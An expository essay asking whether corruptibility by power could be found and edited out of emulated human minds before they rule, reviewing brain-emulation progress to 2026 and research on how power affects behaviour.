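# Corruption by Power as a Trait to Find and Dampen in Emulated Minds

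## Power, emulated minds and the proposal to edit them

Corruption by power is a change for the worse in a person's motives or judgement caused by holding power. The historian Lord Acton gave the idea its best-known wording in 1887, when he wrote that power tends to corrupt. Psychologists have tested it for about fifty years and still disagree about how often it happens, to whom, and how.

A separate field of research tries to copy brains into computers. An emulation, or upload, is a particular person's mind running as software from a detailed copy of that person's brain. Engineers can change software in ways that no surgeon can change a brain, which suggests finding the features that would make a given person behave badly in power and weakening them in the emulation before it rules anybody. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the evidence about power comes from living people, and applying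 it to emulations is inference at best.

### Power, status, authority and dominance

Much of the later psychology of power builds on a theory from *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003). The paper defines power as a person's relative capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing. Under this definition, a landlord who could evict a tenant has power over the tenant even if the eviction never happens.

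*Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, Psych Safety's summary of the paper, notes that the definition deliberately leaves out status, dominance and formal office, which often accompany power. Status is the respect that other people grant someone. A retired chess champion may have a great deal of it and still be unable to hire, fire, pay or punish anyone. Dominance is behaviour aimed at getting power. A man who barks orders at strangers in a railway station shows plenty of dominance, but he has no power if they ignore him. Power can also occur without any of the three, as when someone inherits the only well in a dry village but holds no office, isn't admired by the neighbours and has never pushed anyone around.

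Keltner and colleagues treat authority as power that comes from an institutional role. Authority in this sense can exist without status or dominance, as with a mild tax inspector whom nobody admires, but it cannot exist without power. A person can still hold the role without the power, as when a governor keeps the title after the police have stopped obeying.

Prison guards control most of an inmate's day and get little respect for it, so when guards turn cruel, the lack of respect may cause some of the cruelty that observers attribute to power. Researchers also use the word "dominance" in different ways. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) use it to mean force and intimidation that induce fear, and contrast it with prestige, the respect people earn by sharing expertise. They study both as strategies for gaining rank. Leaders who rose by frightening people may have differed from other people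 before they led anyone.

The definition doesn't include harm either. Sturm and Antonakis (2013), in their research review *Interpersonal Power*, note that the consequences of power are not predictably negative, and that power also frees people to express themselves. For example, a generous person with a large budget may give more away.

### What counts as an emulation

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain, given the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent a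 memory. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

The proposal needs an emulation in this strict sense. A simulation trained on a governor's speeches could give mild and fair answers while containing nothing that corresponds to the governor's vanity, so an editor would have nothing to weaken. Its answers would also be poor evidence of what the governor would do after five years of unchecked power, since none of the speeches came from that situation.

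A model can qualify as an emulation and still match the original poorly. Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard, which they call a minimal brain emulation, but stress that a model above it is only a candidate whose accuracy must still be measured. Their report does not cover the preservation of personality, although one of its scales for grading a model's outputs runs from no personality traits to a complete profile. A copy could walk, talk and remember like the original but have a slightly different temperament. Behaviour under great power would be among the hardest things to check, because most people never display it.

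### Brain emulation by late 2026

Any emulation starts with a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. By the autumn of 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had complete connectomes of the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, and were still correcting the one for larval zebrafish. In the mouse, they had densely reconstructed one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human sample was also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers had fully proofread 104 neurons among its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Modellers also need recordings of neural activity to set and check what the connectome does not specify, and these were further behind. Nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution.

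In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed and fed, and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that the brain model came from work that Philip Shiu and colleagues had published in 2024, and that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), called the fly a work in progress. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the brain emulation organisation Carboncopies, rejected Eon's claim and asked the field to agree on tests of success before anyone claims it.

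*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), published in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, examines how much of the emulated fly brain built by Shiu and colleagues comes from measurement. The wiring and the number of contacts between cells are measured. A separate program predicts from the images which chemical each synapse uses. The model gives every neuron the same firing threshold, time constants and membrane resistance, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. Even in this crude model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons makes activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it does in the animal.

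The most informative test came in October. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of 172,433 neurons from one fly's brain and nerve cord, used the earlier model's parameters untuned, and let the network steer a simulated fly towards smells in arenas with walls. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources. When they shuffled each neuron's partners but kept the number and sign of its connections, it reached only 18%, so the specific wiring matters. They then weakened certain synapses using a rule modelled on dopamine, and the fly turned away from a smell it had previously approached.

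That result is the closest anyone has come so far to changing a disposition in a model built from a brain, but the same study also shows the model's limits. Of 15 neural pathways with a known role in behaviour, seven met the criteria that Minnick and colleagues had set beforehand. Some of the others needed electrical synapses or background activity, which the wiring diagram does not record. In the model, a smell activated 68% of the neurons in a region where a living fly uses 5 to 10%, until the team reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 0.15 of its original value. Walking came from a fixed rule that converted the firing of leg neurons into steps. According to its subtitle, the November 2026 preprint *The cyborg fly* found a similar division, with reflexes surviving engineered actuators while coordination needs stand-ins.

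In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault discussed the online demonstrations that followed a newly released map of the male fly's wiring. He wrote that nobody has uploaded a fly and that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. He also pointed out that fly brains are much alike from one animal to the next and that much of their function depends on wiring, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. A person's character presumably depends heavily on learned synaptic strengths, and a connectome gives only the number of contacts, which is an imperfect guide to strength.

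Forecasts for emulating human brains are therefore imprecise. Eon says it plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, within two years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that new methods could let researchers map a mouse brain for about $100 million in about five years. A 2023 estimate was billions of dollars and up to 17 years. Its author expects the first human brain on a computer in the next few decades, not the next few years. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* described a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and reported doubts about its feasibility and use. A model that learns to reproduce recordings would be a simulation, as defined above, unless it also reproduced the causes behind them.

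### Why an emulation would be an unusual ruler

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute discusses the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* He gives two reasons why emulations might become very powerful if the technology arrives. They might think much faster than biological people, on faster hardware, and they might copy themselves as easily as people copy files, so one emulation could become a large population of fast thinkers.

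An emulation running at a hundred times human speed would live through ten years in office in about five weeks, so any harm that builds up with time in power could develop before a parliament next met to prevent it. Speed is also the least certain of the advantages. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulating a mammal-sized brain even in real time, with simplified neurons, strains current memory and connections between processors.

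A human autocrat has to rule through other people, who may refuse, leak or defect. An emulation could staff the ministries with copies of itself, but then every office would share any weakness in its character. Copying would also help anyone examining a candidate, who could test how one copy handles power while the original waited.

Many bad governments have ended only because the ruler died. An emulated ruler would not age as a body does, although it would still need hardware, electricity and people or machines to maintain both, and a mind that lived for centuries might change in ways nobody has had the chance to observe. Finally, an emulation would be open to editing. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes scanning a brain, loading the result into a computer and then enhancing its capacity, but the same access would allow other changes. A ruler could use it to remove its own scruples.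 The proposal would use it earlier, to dampen corruption by power, and its supporters have to answer those who hold that nobody should trust an emulation with great power, edited or not.

### Three ways of studying power

Psychologists have learned about the effects of power from three kinds of study. Each kind has different weaknesses, so a finding from one may not hold in another.

In recall priming, experimenters ask some participants to write about a time when they had power over someone and others to write about a time when someone had power over them. Everyone then does the same task, such as judging faces or dividing money. Participants are assigned to the essays at random, so a difference between the groups comes from the writing. But nobody has gained any power. The essay may change participants' mood, remind them of a particular boss, or let them guess what the experimenter hopes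 to see. At most, the method can show how thinking about power affects people for the next few minutes.

Other experimenters randomly make one participant the manager and let that person set another's pay or hand out tasks and penalties. This fits the definition of power, since the manager can in fact give and withhold. Such experiments can show that control over others changes behaviour within the session. But the stakes are usually small, the role lasts an hour or so, and a student who plays the manager harshly may be following a common idea of how managers act.

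Studies of people in real office involve higher stakes and longer periods than laboratory experiments, but they can't assign people to power at random. If office-holders turn out more callous than other people, office may have made them so, callous people may win office more often, or office may let people show a callousness they had concealed. Comparing the same person before and after taking office helps, but age, stress and the demands of the job change over the same years. One study that Psych Safety describes found that US Supreme Court justices writing for a minority reasoned in a more complex way than justices writing for a unanimous court. That fits the idea that being in a weaker position makes people think harder, but it could equally be because dissenters have an opposing argument to answer, unlike a unanimous court.

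A case for corruption by power therefore has to combine different kinds of evidence. The experiments show causation only at a small scale, while it is doubtful whether the larger-scale studies of people in office show causation at all. None of the three methods has been applied to emulations.

### The proposal as five premises

Dampening means editing a mind to make it less corruptible while changing its other capacities as little as possible. The case for dampening an emulation before it rules needs all of the following.

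1. Holding power makes some people treat others worse.
2. The change depends on features of the mind that were present beforehand.
3. Those features can be found in an emulation before it has power.
4. They can be dampened without destroying what good rule requires.
5. Doing so is permissible and adds safety beyond what limits on power provide.

Premises 1 and 2 concern living people, so psychologists can test them now. Premise 1 is limited to "some people" because the argument doesn't require an average effect, and an average could mislead. If power made half of all people kinder and half crueller by the same amount, the average effect would be zero, but there would be a very strong reason to examine candidates. The argument does require power to be the cause. If bad rulers were already bad before they gained power, the sensible response would be to choose better people, and editing minds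 would need another justification.

Premise 2 could be false even if premise 1 were true. Flattery, secrecy and the absence of anyone who can say no might corrupt nearly everyone to about the same degree, in which case the thing to change would be the court around the ruler.

Premises 3 and 4 are about machines that do not exist, so evidence from people bears on them only indirectly. It can show whether corruptibility has a stable, recognisable basis in the brain and whether that basis also supports something a ruler needs, such as nerve or the willingness to decide. Premise 4 also depends on the technical means of editing, because it may be possible to find a feature but not to reduce it without changing others.

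Premise 5 combines a moral claim with a comparative one. Even a safe and effective edit might be wrong, for instance if the person never agreed to it. An edit might also be harmless but pointless, if courts, term limits and divided control of the hardware already gave as much protection as possible.

The argument works only if all of its premises are true, so moderate confidence in each leaves little confidence in the argument as a whole. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all of them together about a 33% chance.

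## Four explanations of why the powerful behave badly

People in power seem to behave badly more often than people without it. This is the usual evidence for premise 1, that holding power makes some people treat others worse, but corruption by power is only one of at least four possible explanations.

Suppose a country's mayors steal more than its other residents do. One explanation is corruption by power, meaning that office may have changed the mayors' motives so that they now want or excuse things they would once have refused. A second is that office revealed them, because they may always have been willing to steal but had no treasury to steal from. A third is selection, since thieves may be more likely than honest people to run for mayor and win. The fourth is incentives. If the governing party demands a cut of every building contract and ruins any mayor who doesn't deliver it, an ordinary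 person who becomes mayor has to steal or resign.

All four explanations could be true of the same country, and even of the same mayor, but they make different predictions. Filling the office by lottery would stop selection but not the other three. If incentives explain a mayor's behavior, she should go back to behaving as she did before once she retires, whereas changed motives could outlast the job. If power revealed motives she already had, she would have stolen years earlier given a safe chance.

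People who quote Acton often mix these explanations. Edge's short essay *Power Tends To Corrupt, And Absolute Power Corrupts Absolutely* applies Acton's maxim to Hitler and Stalin and then blames a lack of controls, which is an explanation based on incentives. James Madison separated two of the explanations in a passage of the *Federalist* that the lecture slides *Influence over Elected Officials* (2019) quote. He wanted a constitution first to obtain wise and virtuous rulers, which assumes that people differ before they rule, and then to take precautions to keep them virtuous in office, which assumes that good people can go bad.

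### The sincere revolutionary

An invented case shows how hard it is to choose between the explanations. A young man joins an outlawed movement because he thinks the government robs the poor. He gives away his inheritance, goes to prison twice and never informs on a comrade. The movement wins, and fifteen years later he rules the country, his cousins own its mines, and he has had most of his old comrades killed.

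This looks like corruption by power, since a man who wanted only wealth could have found it more easily elsewhere. But even if his ideals were sincere, power may only have revealed them. They may have permitted the killings from the start, before he was in a position to order any. One reader of an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, discussed below, asked whether Stalin, before he held power, would have denied that preserving communism was worth sending many opponents to labour camps. If he would have agreed, power gave him the means without changing his principles.

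The selection explanation concerns the whole movement, not just the man who came to lead it. The movement may have had a thousand sincere members, most of whom would have ruled decently. To become leader, he had to beat the others, and a readiness to destroy rivals helps in that contest. Observers who wonder what happened to the idealist are studying only the winner, who was less typical of the movement's idealists than those who lost.

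Incentives alone could also explain why the powerful behave badly. A man who took power by force has shown everyone else that force works. If he spares the officers who plot against him, one of the plots may succeed, and the next ruler will be someone who doesn't spare plotters. Over time the only rulers left are the ones who kill, however they felt about killing when they took power.

His biography alone can't settle the matter. Private letters from before the revolution would help, because they might show what he already thought permissible. His behaviour in a safe and comfortable retirement would also help, but tyrants seldom retire that way.

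### Yudkowsky's evolutionary account

Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, has proposed an evolutionary explanation of why a sincere revolutionary can still become a tyrant.

1. Among our ancestors, a man who used power to take several wives and favour his own children left more descendants, other things equal, than a man who did not.
2. Nobody would back a challenger who announced that plan. A challenger could lie about it, but people are imperfect liars and others might notice.
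3. Natural selection could therefore favour men who honestly believed that the present rulers were corrupt and that the good of the tribe required replacing them.
4. The same men also inherited a disposition to enjoy power once they had it. The new ruler finds it sweet. Several wives seem a fair reward for his labours, and his children seem more deserving than other people's.
5. The next generation looks at him, sees a corrupt ruler and starts again.

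The revolutionary never plans to betray anyone. The disposition is in his brain from birth, but he doesn't know about it, and he could not campaign so convincingly if he did. The account describes corruption by power because his motives change when he gains power. It also supports premise 2 because that change depends on a disposition he already had.

Yudkowsky adds evidence from his own life. A reporter had written an unfair article about him, and he wrote an account of what that felt like. While writing, he realised that if he published it as journalism, he could tell only his side and make the reporter look bad without being challenged. The thought alone gave him a surge of pleasure, which he compares to the high of making a discovery or acting altruistically. He recognised the feeling for what it was and sat still until it faded a few minutes later. He concluded that people whom power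 corrupts are not "evil mutants" and that a less reflective person might have gone along with the feeling.

The anecdote is weak evidence. Yudkowsky already held the theory when he had the experience. He was also thinking about someone who had just wronged him, so he may have been enjoying the prospect of revenge. A better test would check whether people feel the same surge when they imagine unchecked power over strangers they have no grudge against.

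He believes that people can resist the temptation, and he considers it less insidious than confirmation bias, the habit of noticing mainly what supports one's beliefs. But he warns people who have resisted once not to conclude that they would make safe tyrants. He thinks they should look for ways to avoid seizing power at all. Supporters of dampening have to answer that warning, because their proposal would treat a successful edit as a qualification for ruling.

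### Objections to the account

Hunter-gatherer bands were fairly egalitarian, as Yudkowsky points out. If no man in a band could rise far above the others, few men ever had much power to exploit, and natural selection had little opportunity to shape a response to it. A defender of the evolutionary account can reply that the other men kept would-be chiefs down because some men did try to become chiefs, and that small advantages in wives or food would add up over many generations. One reader suggested that the result is a mechanism adapted to making the most of a little power, now operating in people who suddenly gain a great deal of it. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the account much less specific about how someone with power over millions would behave.

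Another reader objected that Hitler and Stalin didn't behave as the theory predicts. He said they used their nearly total power to get more power and to hurt enemies, and showed little of the self-indulgence it would have allowed. An explanation based on wives and children seems to fit a greedy chief better than either of them.

A more general objection does not rely on evolved psychology. On this view, morality is a way of settling conflicts among people of roughly equal strength, who each do better by compromising than by fighting. Someone far stronger than everyone else has less need to compromise and can push the others aside. This would hold for almost any creature whose preferences sometimes conflict with those of others, including an emulation that takes no pleasure in power. If this is right, the difference in strength is the cause, and an editor searching the ruler's mind for a special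 circuit for corruption would not find one.

Carl Shulman argued that Yudkowsky relied too much on the idea that human minds are all alike. Natural selection can keep several types of person in a population when a type does well only while it is rare. For example, a few ruthless people may prosper among trusting neighbours but do badly once everyone is ruthless. Shulman also cited evidence that genes account for some of the variation in how generously people behave in the dictator game, in which one player splits a sum of money and the other must accept the split. He expected different institutions, such as Silicon Valley, democratic elections and China's internal politics, to put different types of people in charge.

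If everybody carries the disposition, an editor would have to treat every candidate and would have no naturally immune brain to copy from. If only some people carry it, the editor could compare those whom power changes with those whom it doesn't, and may find that choosing someone from the second group is easier than editing anyone. Evidence on the traits that moderate the effect of power is relevant to which of these is true.

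### Managers chosen at random

In 1972, David Kipnis ran an early and influential experiment with assigned managers, which *Replication of Kipnis’ “Does Power Corrupt?”* (MacLellan, 2013) describes in detail. Twenty-eight business students supervised workers from a distance on a simulated task. Kipnis told half of the students that they could use institutional powers, such as giving raises, deducting pay and transferring workers. The other half did not have these powers. The students with powers relied on persuasion in only 32 (16%) of their 198 attempts to influence workers, while the students without powers relied on it every time.

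That contrast is less striking than it sounds, because students without powers could use little except persuasion. Giving a raise is also not an abuse when the job includes giving raises. The opinions the students formed of their workers are more informative. Students with powers rated their workers lower, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the less they thought the worker was worth. Only 35% of the students with powers wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 79% of those without. Kipnis found no difference in self-esteem between the groups.

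Chance decided who got the powers, so selection can't explain these gaps. Revealing also explains the ratings poorly, because students in both groups should have started with similar opinions of workers. Power seems to have changed their judgement, probably through a fairly ordinary inference about why workers made an effort. Supervisors without powers were almost three times as likely as those with powers to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation. Those with powers tended to credit something external such as pay, and a supervisor who has just offered someone a raise has a sensible reason to think the raise caused the effort.

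The experiment was also tiny, with only 14 students in each group. The 35% and 79% correspond to about 5 and 11 people, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. All the participants studied business, and MacLellan cites a 1973 finding that such students score higher than working managers on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others. MacLellan found no published replication, even after writing to experts in the field. His own pilot, with business and development students, recorded only 28 attempts at influence. Participants used power in one of the 12 attempts made without granted powers and in one of the 16 made with them. The pilot is too small to overturn Kipnis's result, but it does not support the idea that people use such powers in every time and place.

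By contrast, *When Power Does Not Corrupt* (Overbeck and Park, 2001) reports two studies of an email role play in which participants with high-power roles told their less powerful correspondents apart better than powerless participants did with theirs. In a third study, this advantage shrank when the task directed the powerful towards the organisation's goals. Their power was the same, so the difference came from what the role required, which fits the incentives explanation.

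### Politicians who barely won

The outcome of a very close election is nearly random. Candidates who barely win probably resemble those who barely lose, so a later difference between the two groups is likely to come from holding office. Economists and political scientists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

*Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (Enemark et al., 2016) compared Zambian politicians who had narrowly won an election with those who had narrowly lost, using games that measure reciprocity, or returning favours. Holding office increased reciprocity. This is some of the best evidence that office changes how real politicians behave, because the design removes most of the selection bias that affects other comparisons.

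It does not show that office made them worse. As Enemark and colleagues note, reciprocity underlies bribery, but it also underlies vote trading and ordinary services to constituents. A politician who learns to keep bargains becomes a better colleague and, in some settings, more likely to return a favour for a bribe. *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, by Armand, Coutts and colleagues, describes a game in which citizens in northern Mozambique could offer bribes to political leaders. Citizens sent bribes to leaders whom the researchers had separately observed taking community money, and these leaders were likely to return the favour. Part of this corrupt behaviour reflected trust, which the researchers measured with a standard game.

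The Zambian result also doesn't show which part of holding office mattered. Winners had power, but they also spent their days among people whose work involved trading favours, so they may have picked up the habit from colleagues rather than acted on a motive that power brought out. *Time in Office and the Changing Gender Gap in Dishonesty* (2021) offers a similar hypothesis, that office should change women more than men where political culture is further from women's earlier experience. If that is right, much of the change comes from the people office-holders spend time with.

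The temptations of office also vary from place to place. Berg (2020), in *On the Returns to Holding Political Office*, applied the same design to Swedish candidates in local elections between 1991 and 2006. Those who barely won a seat earned no more, in the short or long run, than candidates of the same party who barely missed one. Where winning a seat doesn't raise income, people who mainly want money have less reason to compete for it.

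### People before and after promotion

Researchers can also follow people for years as some of them become leaders. Asselmann, Holst and Specht did this in *Longitudinal Bidirectional Associations between Personality and Becoming a Leader* (2022), using a German household panel that included 2,683 leaders and 33,663 non-leaders. They examined the five years before promotion and the five years after, according to *First risk-prone, then self-confident*, a summary published by the Berlin science park Adlershof.

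The journal version (2023) reports that future leaders were more extraverted, open and emotionally stable than others years before they led anyone. Their personalities also shifted as the promotion approached. According to the German summary, Adlershof's *Zur Führung wird man nicht geboren*, the shifted traits afterwards returned to their starting level, while self-esteem rose over the long term.

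The timing complicates simple before-and-after comparisons. A researcher who first measured people in the month of their promotion, an unusual time for them, might mistake their return to normal for an effect of power. The early differences also show that selection occurs in ordinary workplaces, although few people would call the selected traits vices.

*Can becoming a leader change your personality?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared employees who rose to leadership with similar employees who did not, in two studies using American and Australian data, each with three rounds of measurement. On average, the new leaders became slightly more conscientious, meaning more organised and dependable, and the growing demands of their jobs accounted for part of the increase. Their emotional stability did not change significantly. Neither study measured how leaders treated their subordinates, and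 a supervisor whom the company can dismiss is a poor stand-in for a ruler whom nobody can dismiss. Still, anyone who claims that power reliably spoils character has to explain why these leaders showed so little sign of it.

### Who gets chosen

Selfish people can reach office because some voters prefer them. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment in which groups elected representatives to play a game where everyone gains if all contribute, but each player saves by contributing less. Representatives re-elected after the first game had contributed significantly less than those voted out, although the comparison rested on only 15 observations. After the second game, the difference was no longer significant. Selfish players gave 71% of their votes to selfish candidates, and fair players gave 79% of theirs to fair ones.

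Candidates can also gain power by cheating. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior* describes an experiment in which some participants gained power by reporting false numbers. They later gave less money to others than honest power-holders did. When the recipients could veto the division, the cheaters became more generous, though their character had not changed.

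### A worked example

An invented example illustrates how much selection matters to the proposal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are already disposed to abuse power. Of these, 30% gain office, compared with 10% of the other 900, perhaps because ruthlessness helps in campaigns. That makes 120 rulers, of whom 30 were disposed to abuse power and 90 were not. If all 30 abuse their power and office corrupts 20% of the 90, or 18 people, the country has 48 abusive rulers, 40% of the total.

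Perfect dampening prevents the 18 cases in which holding office corrupted the ruler, but not the other 30, in which the ruler abused power without being corrupted by it. The share of abusive rulers falls from 40% to 25%.

If *s* is the share of rulers who were disposed to abuse power before taking office and *c* is the share of the rest whom office corrupts, the share of abusers is *s* + *c*(1 − *s*). Dampening can remove only the second term, which is 15% of rulers when *s* is 25% and *c* is 20%.

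Selection accounts for half of the 30-point gap between the 40% of rulers who are abusive and the 10% of candidates who were disposed to be, because disposed people make up 10% of candidates but 25% of rulers. An observer who saw only the totals would probably credit power with the whole gap and expect too much from dampening. A fairer contest would correct the selection effect without changing anyone's mind. If disposed candidates won office at the same 10% rate as everybody else, 10 of every 100 rulers would be disposed. Office would corrupt 18 of the other 90, so 28% of rulers would be abusive. The total would fall by 12 points rather than 15 because a larger share of rulers would be people whom office could corrupt. A fair contest and perfect dampening together would bring the figure to 10%.

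### What an editor could achieve

Dampening works as its supporters hope only if power changes people's motives. If Yudkowsky is right about the mechanism, an editor could test a copy of the candidate by giving it unchecked power, look for the surge of pleasure he describes, and try to weaken whatever produces it. Nobody knows whether an editor could identify such a mechanism in an emulation clearly enough to change it.

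If power merely reveals motives, the candidate already has the motive the editor wants to remove. It may be a conviction, such as the belief that opponents of the cause deserve prison, and deleting a conviction is a much larger intervention than weakening a response that has never been active. But testing would be easier. An examiner could offer a copy of the candidate what looks like a safe chance to steal or to punish an enemy, and if the copy took it, the examiner could reject the candidate instead of editing them.

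As the worked example shows, selection limits how much dampening can help. Dampening could even make abuse worse if the public trusted dampened rulers and gave them more power or fewer checks, because the 30 who were disposed to abuse from the start would gain the most.

If incentives explain the abuse, editing the ruler could fail completely. If an office goes to whoever is willing to kill for it, a ruler who has had that willingness edited out will lose the office to someone who still has it. A few dangers might be smaller for an emulation, since one with a secure backup would have less reason to fear assassination.

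## How power affects approach and inhibition

To dampen corruption by power, an editor would have to know what power acts on in the mind. The answer psychologists have tested most is the approach-inhibition theory, which Keltner and colleagues presented in the 2003 paper where they defined power. According to this theory, power works through two systems that the psychologist Jeffrey Gray had proposed earlier. The approach system moves a person towards rewards such as food, money, sex or praise. The inhibition system responds to possible punishment by making a person stop, watch and hold back.

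### From circumstances to behaviour

In this theory, power affects people through their circumstances, so it can affect someone without a bad character. Someone who controls resources has more rewards within reach, and few people can interfere. These rewards and this freedom activate the approach system. Someone without power has fewer rewards within reach, depends on what others decide and has more to fear from them. This threat and constraint activate the inhibition system.

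Suppose a head of department and a trainee on probation attend the same budget meeting. The theory predicts that the head will feel and show more enthusiasm, notice what the department could gain from a new contract, and rely on quick, automatic judgements. The head will also interrupt, make an offer on the spot and take the last biscuit. It predicts that the trainee will feel more anxious, notice who is frowning, reason slowly and deliberately, and keep quiet until someone asks for an opinion.

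Keltner and colleagues also predict that powerful people will tend to see others as means to their own ends, and people without power to see themselves as means to others' ends. This prediction comes closest to describing corruption, since a manager who sees a clerk as a tool has less reason to care what happens to the clerk. The rest of the theory mostly describes boldness, which can do good or harm.

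### Generous and selfish boldness

Suppose a flood cuts off two provinces. Each governor controls an emergency fund and is supposed to collect three signatures before spending it. Both feel confident, think about what they could achieve and ignore the rule. One pays for boats and food within the hour, while the other pays his brother's construction firm.

The theory describes both governors equally well, because each pursued a reward, undeterred by fear of punishment. They differ in what they find rewarding. A more timid governor might have cared just as much about the flooded towns and still waited two days for the signatures.

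An active approach system is therefore different from corruption by power, which requires a person's motives or judgement to get worse. It could lead to corruption, for instance by strengthening greed that had never much influenced the person's behaviour. But if the second governor had always wanted to enrich his brother, and only the fear of arrest had stopped him, losing that fear revealed a motive he already had.

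### The largest test of the theory

Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, tested the predictions with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They gathered 1,712 effect sizes from 432 manuscripts, covering 813 separate samples and 269,534 people. Each effect size measures how strongly power was associated with an outcome. They concluded that the evidence supports the theory well. Power had larger associations with approach outcomes, such as attention to rewards and disinhibited behaviour, than with inhibition outcomes, such as attention to threats and caution.

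According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder*, an article from Sabey's university, they also found that people with power tended to feel more pride, happiness and gratitude, and people without it felt more fear, nervousness and distress. These feelings accounted for most of power's indirect effect on behaviour, while attention and thinking accounted for less.

If that is right, an editor who corrected a ruler's reasoning but left the elation alone might achieve little. However, such data are better evidence that power, feelings and behaviour go together than of which comes first. A manager may feel proud because she won an argument, and a researcher who measures her pride and assertiveness at the same time may conclude that the pride caused the assertiveness. A stronger test would give people power while holding their feelings at the earlier level. No one can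 do this precisely to a living person, but an emulation might allow it.

Sabey compares power to caffeine and says it enhances whatever would normally be there, making considerate leaders more considerate and aggressive ones more aggressive. He points out that power is associated with helping and speaking up as well as with aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. That pattern fits his view, but the same averages would appear if power made everyone bolder in both helpful and harmful ways, so that a single boss both paid for an employee's medical treatment and harassed his secretary. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to know what people were like before they had power.

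### How strong the effects are

*The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) is a smaller meta-analysis that is more informative about corruption, because it separates harmful from helpful behaviour. It pooled 154 papers from 2003 to 2023, 63 in Chinese and 91 in English. Four psychologists sorted 61 kinds of behaviour into approach and inhibition. The table gives the estimated correlation between power and each kind, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

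| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Samples | Correlation with power | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful approach | speaking up, innovating, sharing knowledge | 113 | 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Harmful approach | dishonesty, aggression, corruption | 80 | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Caring inhibition | helping, donating, trusting | 41 | −0.07 | −0.15 to 0.00 |
| Passive inhibition | silence, withdrawal, compliance | 27 | −0.24 | −0.32 to −0.16 |

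Power correlates about equally with harmful and helpful boldness, as the example of the two governors would suggest. The effects are modest. If a correlation of 0.19 holds and both traits follow a bell curve, then of every 100 people in the upper half for power, about 56 will also be in the upper half for harmful approach behaviour, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The figures in the table include a correction for imprecise measurement, which raises them. Without it, the correlation for harmful behaviour is 0.11.

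The correlation between power and harmful approach behaviour varies widely around the average. Wei and Jiao estimate that the middle 80% of true correlations run from −0.17 to 0.51, which implies that in about a quarter of settings, people with more power tend to behave less harmfully. This is compatible with Premise 1, which is only that power makes some people treat others worse, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that power corrupts people in general.

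Wei and Jiao classify helping and donating as inhibition because both involve concern for others, so under their scheme the theory predicts that powerful people will help less. They found a correlation in the predicted direction, but it is too close to zero to be sure of. Sabey's review found that powerful people help more. This disagreement is important because helping is the behaviour that matters most to anyone living under a ruler. It may have arisen because the two teams included different studies or sorted them differently.

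Publication bias could also have inflated the results. Studies that find an effect of power are easier to publish than studies that find none, and pooling hundreds of published studies doesn't correct for the missing ones. Wei and Jiao searched for unpublished dissertations and conference papers, which helps. They also plotted the effect sizes to see whether small studies with weak results were missing, and calculated how many unpublished null results it would take to cancel their findings. They concluded that the bias was minimal. The calculation is a lenient test, because a real effect can pass it even if publication bias has doubled its apparent size.

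### When the predictions fail

The theory does poorly when researchers look at people's actual positions. Wei and Jiao distinguish objective power, such as rank in a company, from subjective power, the feeling of being able to influence others. Subjective power had a correlation of 0.23 with approach behaviour, while objective power had a correlation of only 0.09. The correlation between the two kinds of power was also only 0.42. People with more objective power tend to feel more powerful, which could explain almost all of its small association with approach behaviour.

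People with more objective power showed slightly more inhibited behaviour, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Inhibited behaviour here includes caring for others as well as silence and withdrawal. The result comes from only five samples, and at least one published number for it must be wrong, because the range that the journal's table gives for the true correlations lies entirely above their average.

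Wei and Jiao suggest that some people hold power without noticing it, so their approach system never activates. Their data do not show this directly. A hospital director may know exactly how much power she has and still behave cautiously, because her job includes looking after patients and because auditors read her accounts.

The stronger result for subjective power is also open to doubt, because when the same employee reports how influential he feels and how often he speaks up, a high opinion of himself can raise both answers. Speaking up may also make people feel more influential, as they discover that others listen to them. The figure for objective power is probably a better guide to how a ruler will behave, although a middle manager's rank gives him far less power than control of a state would.

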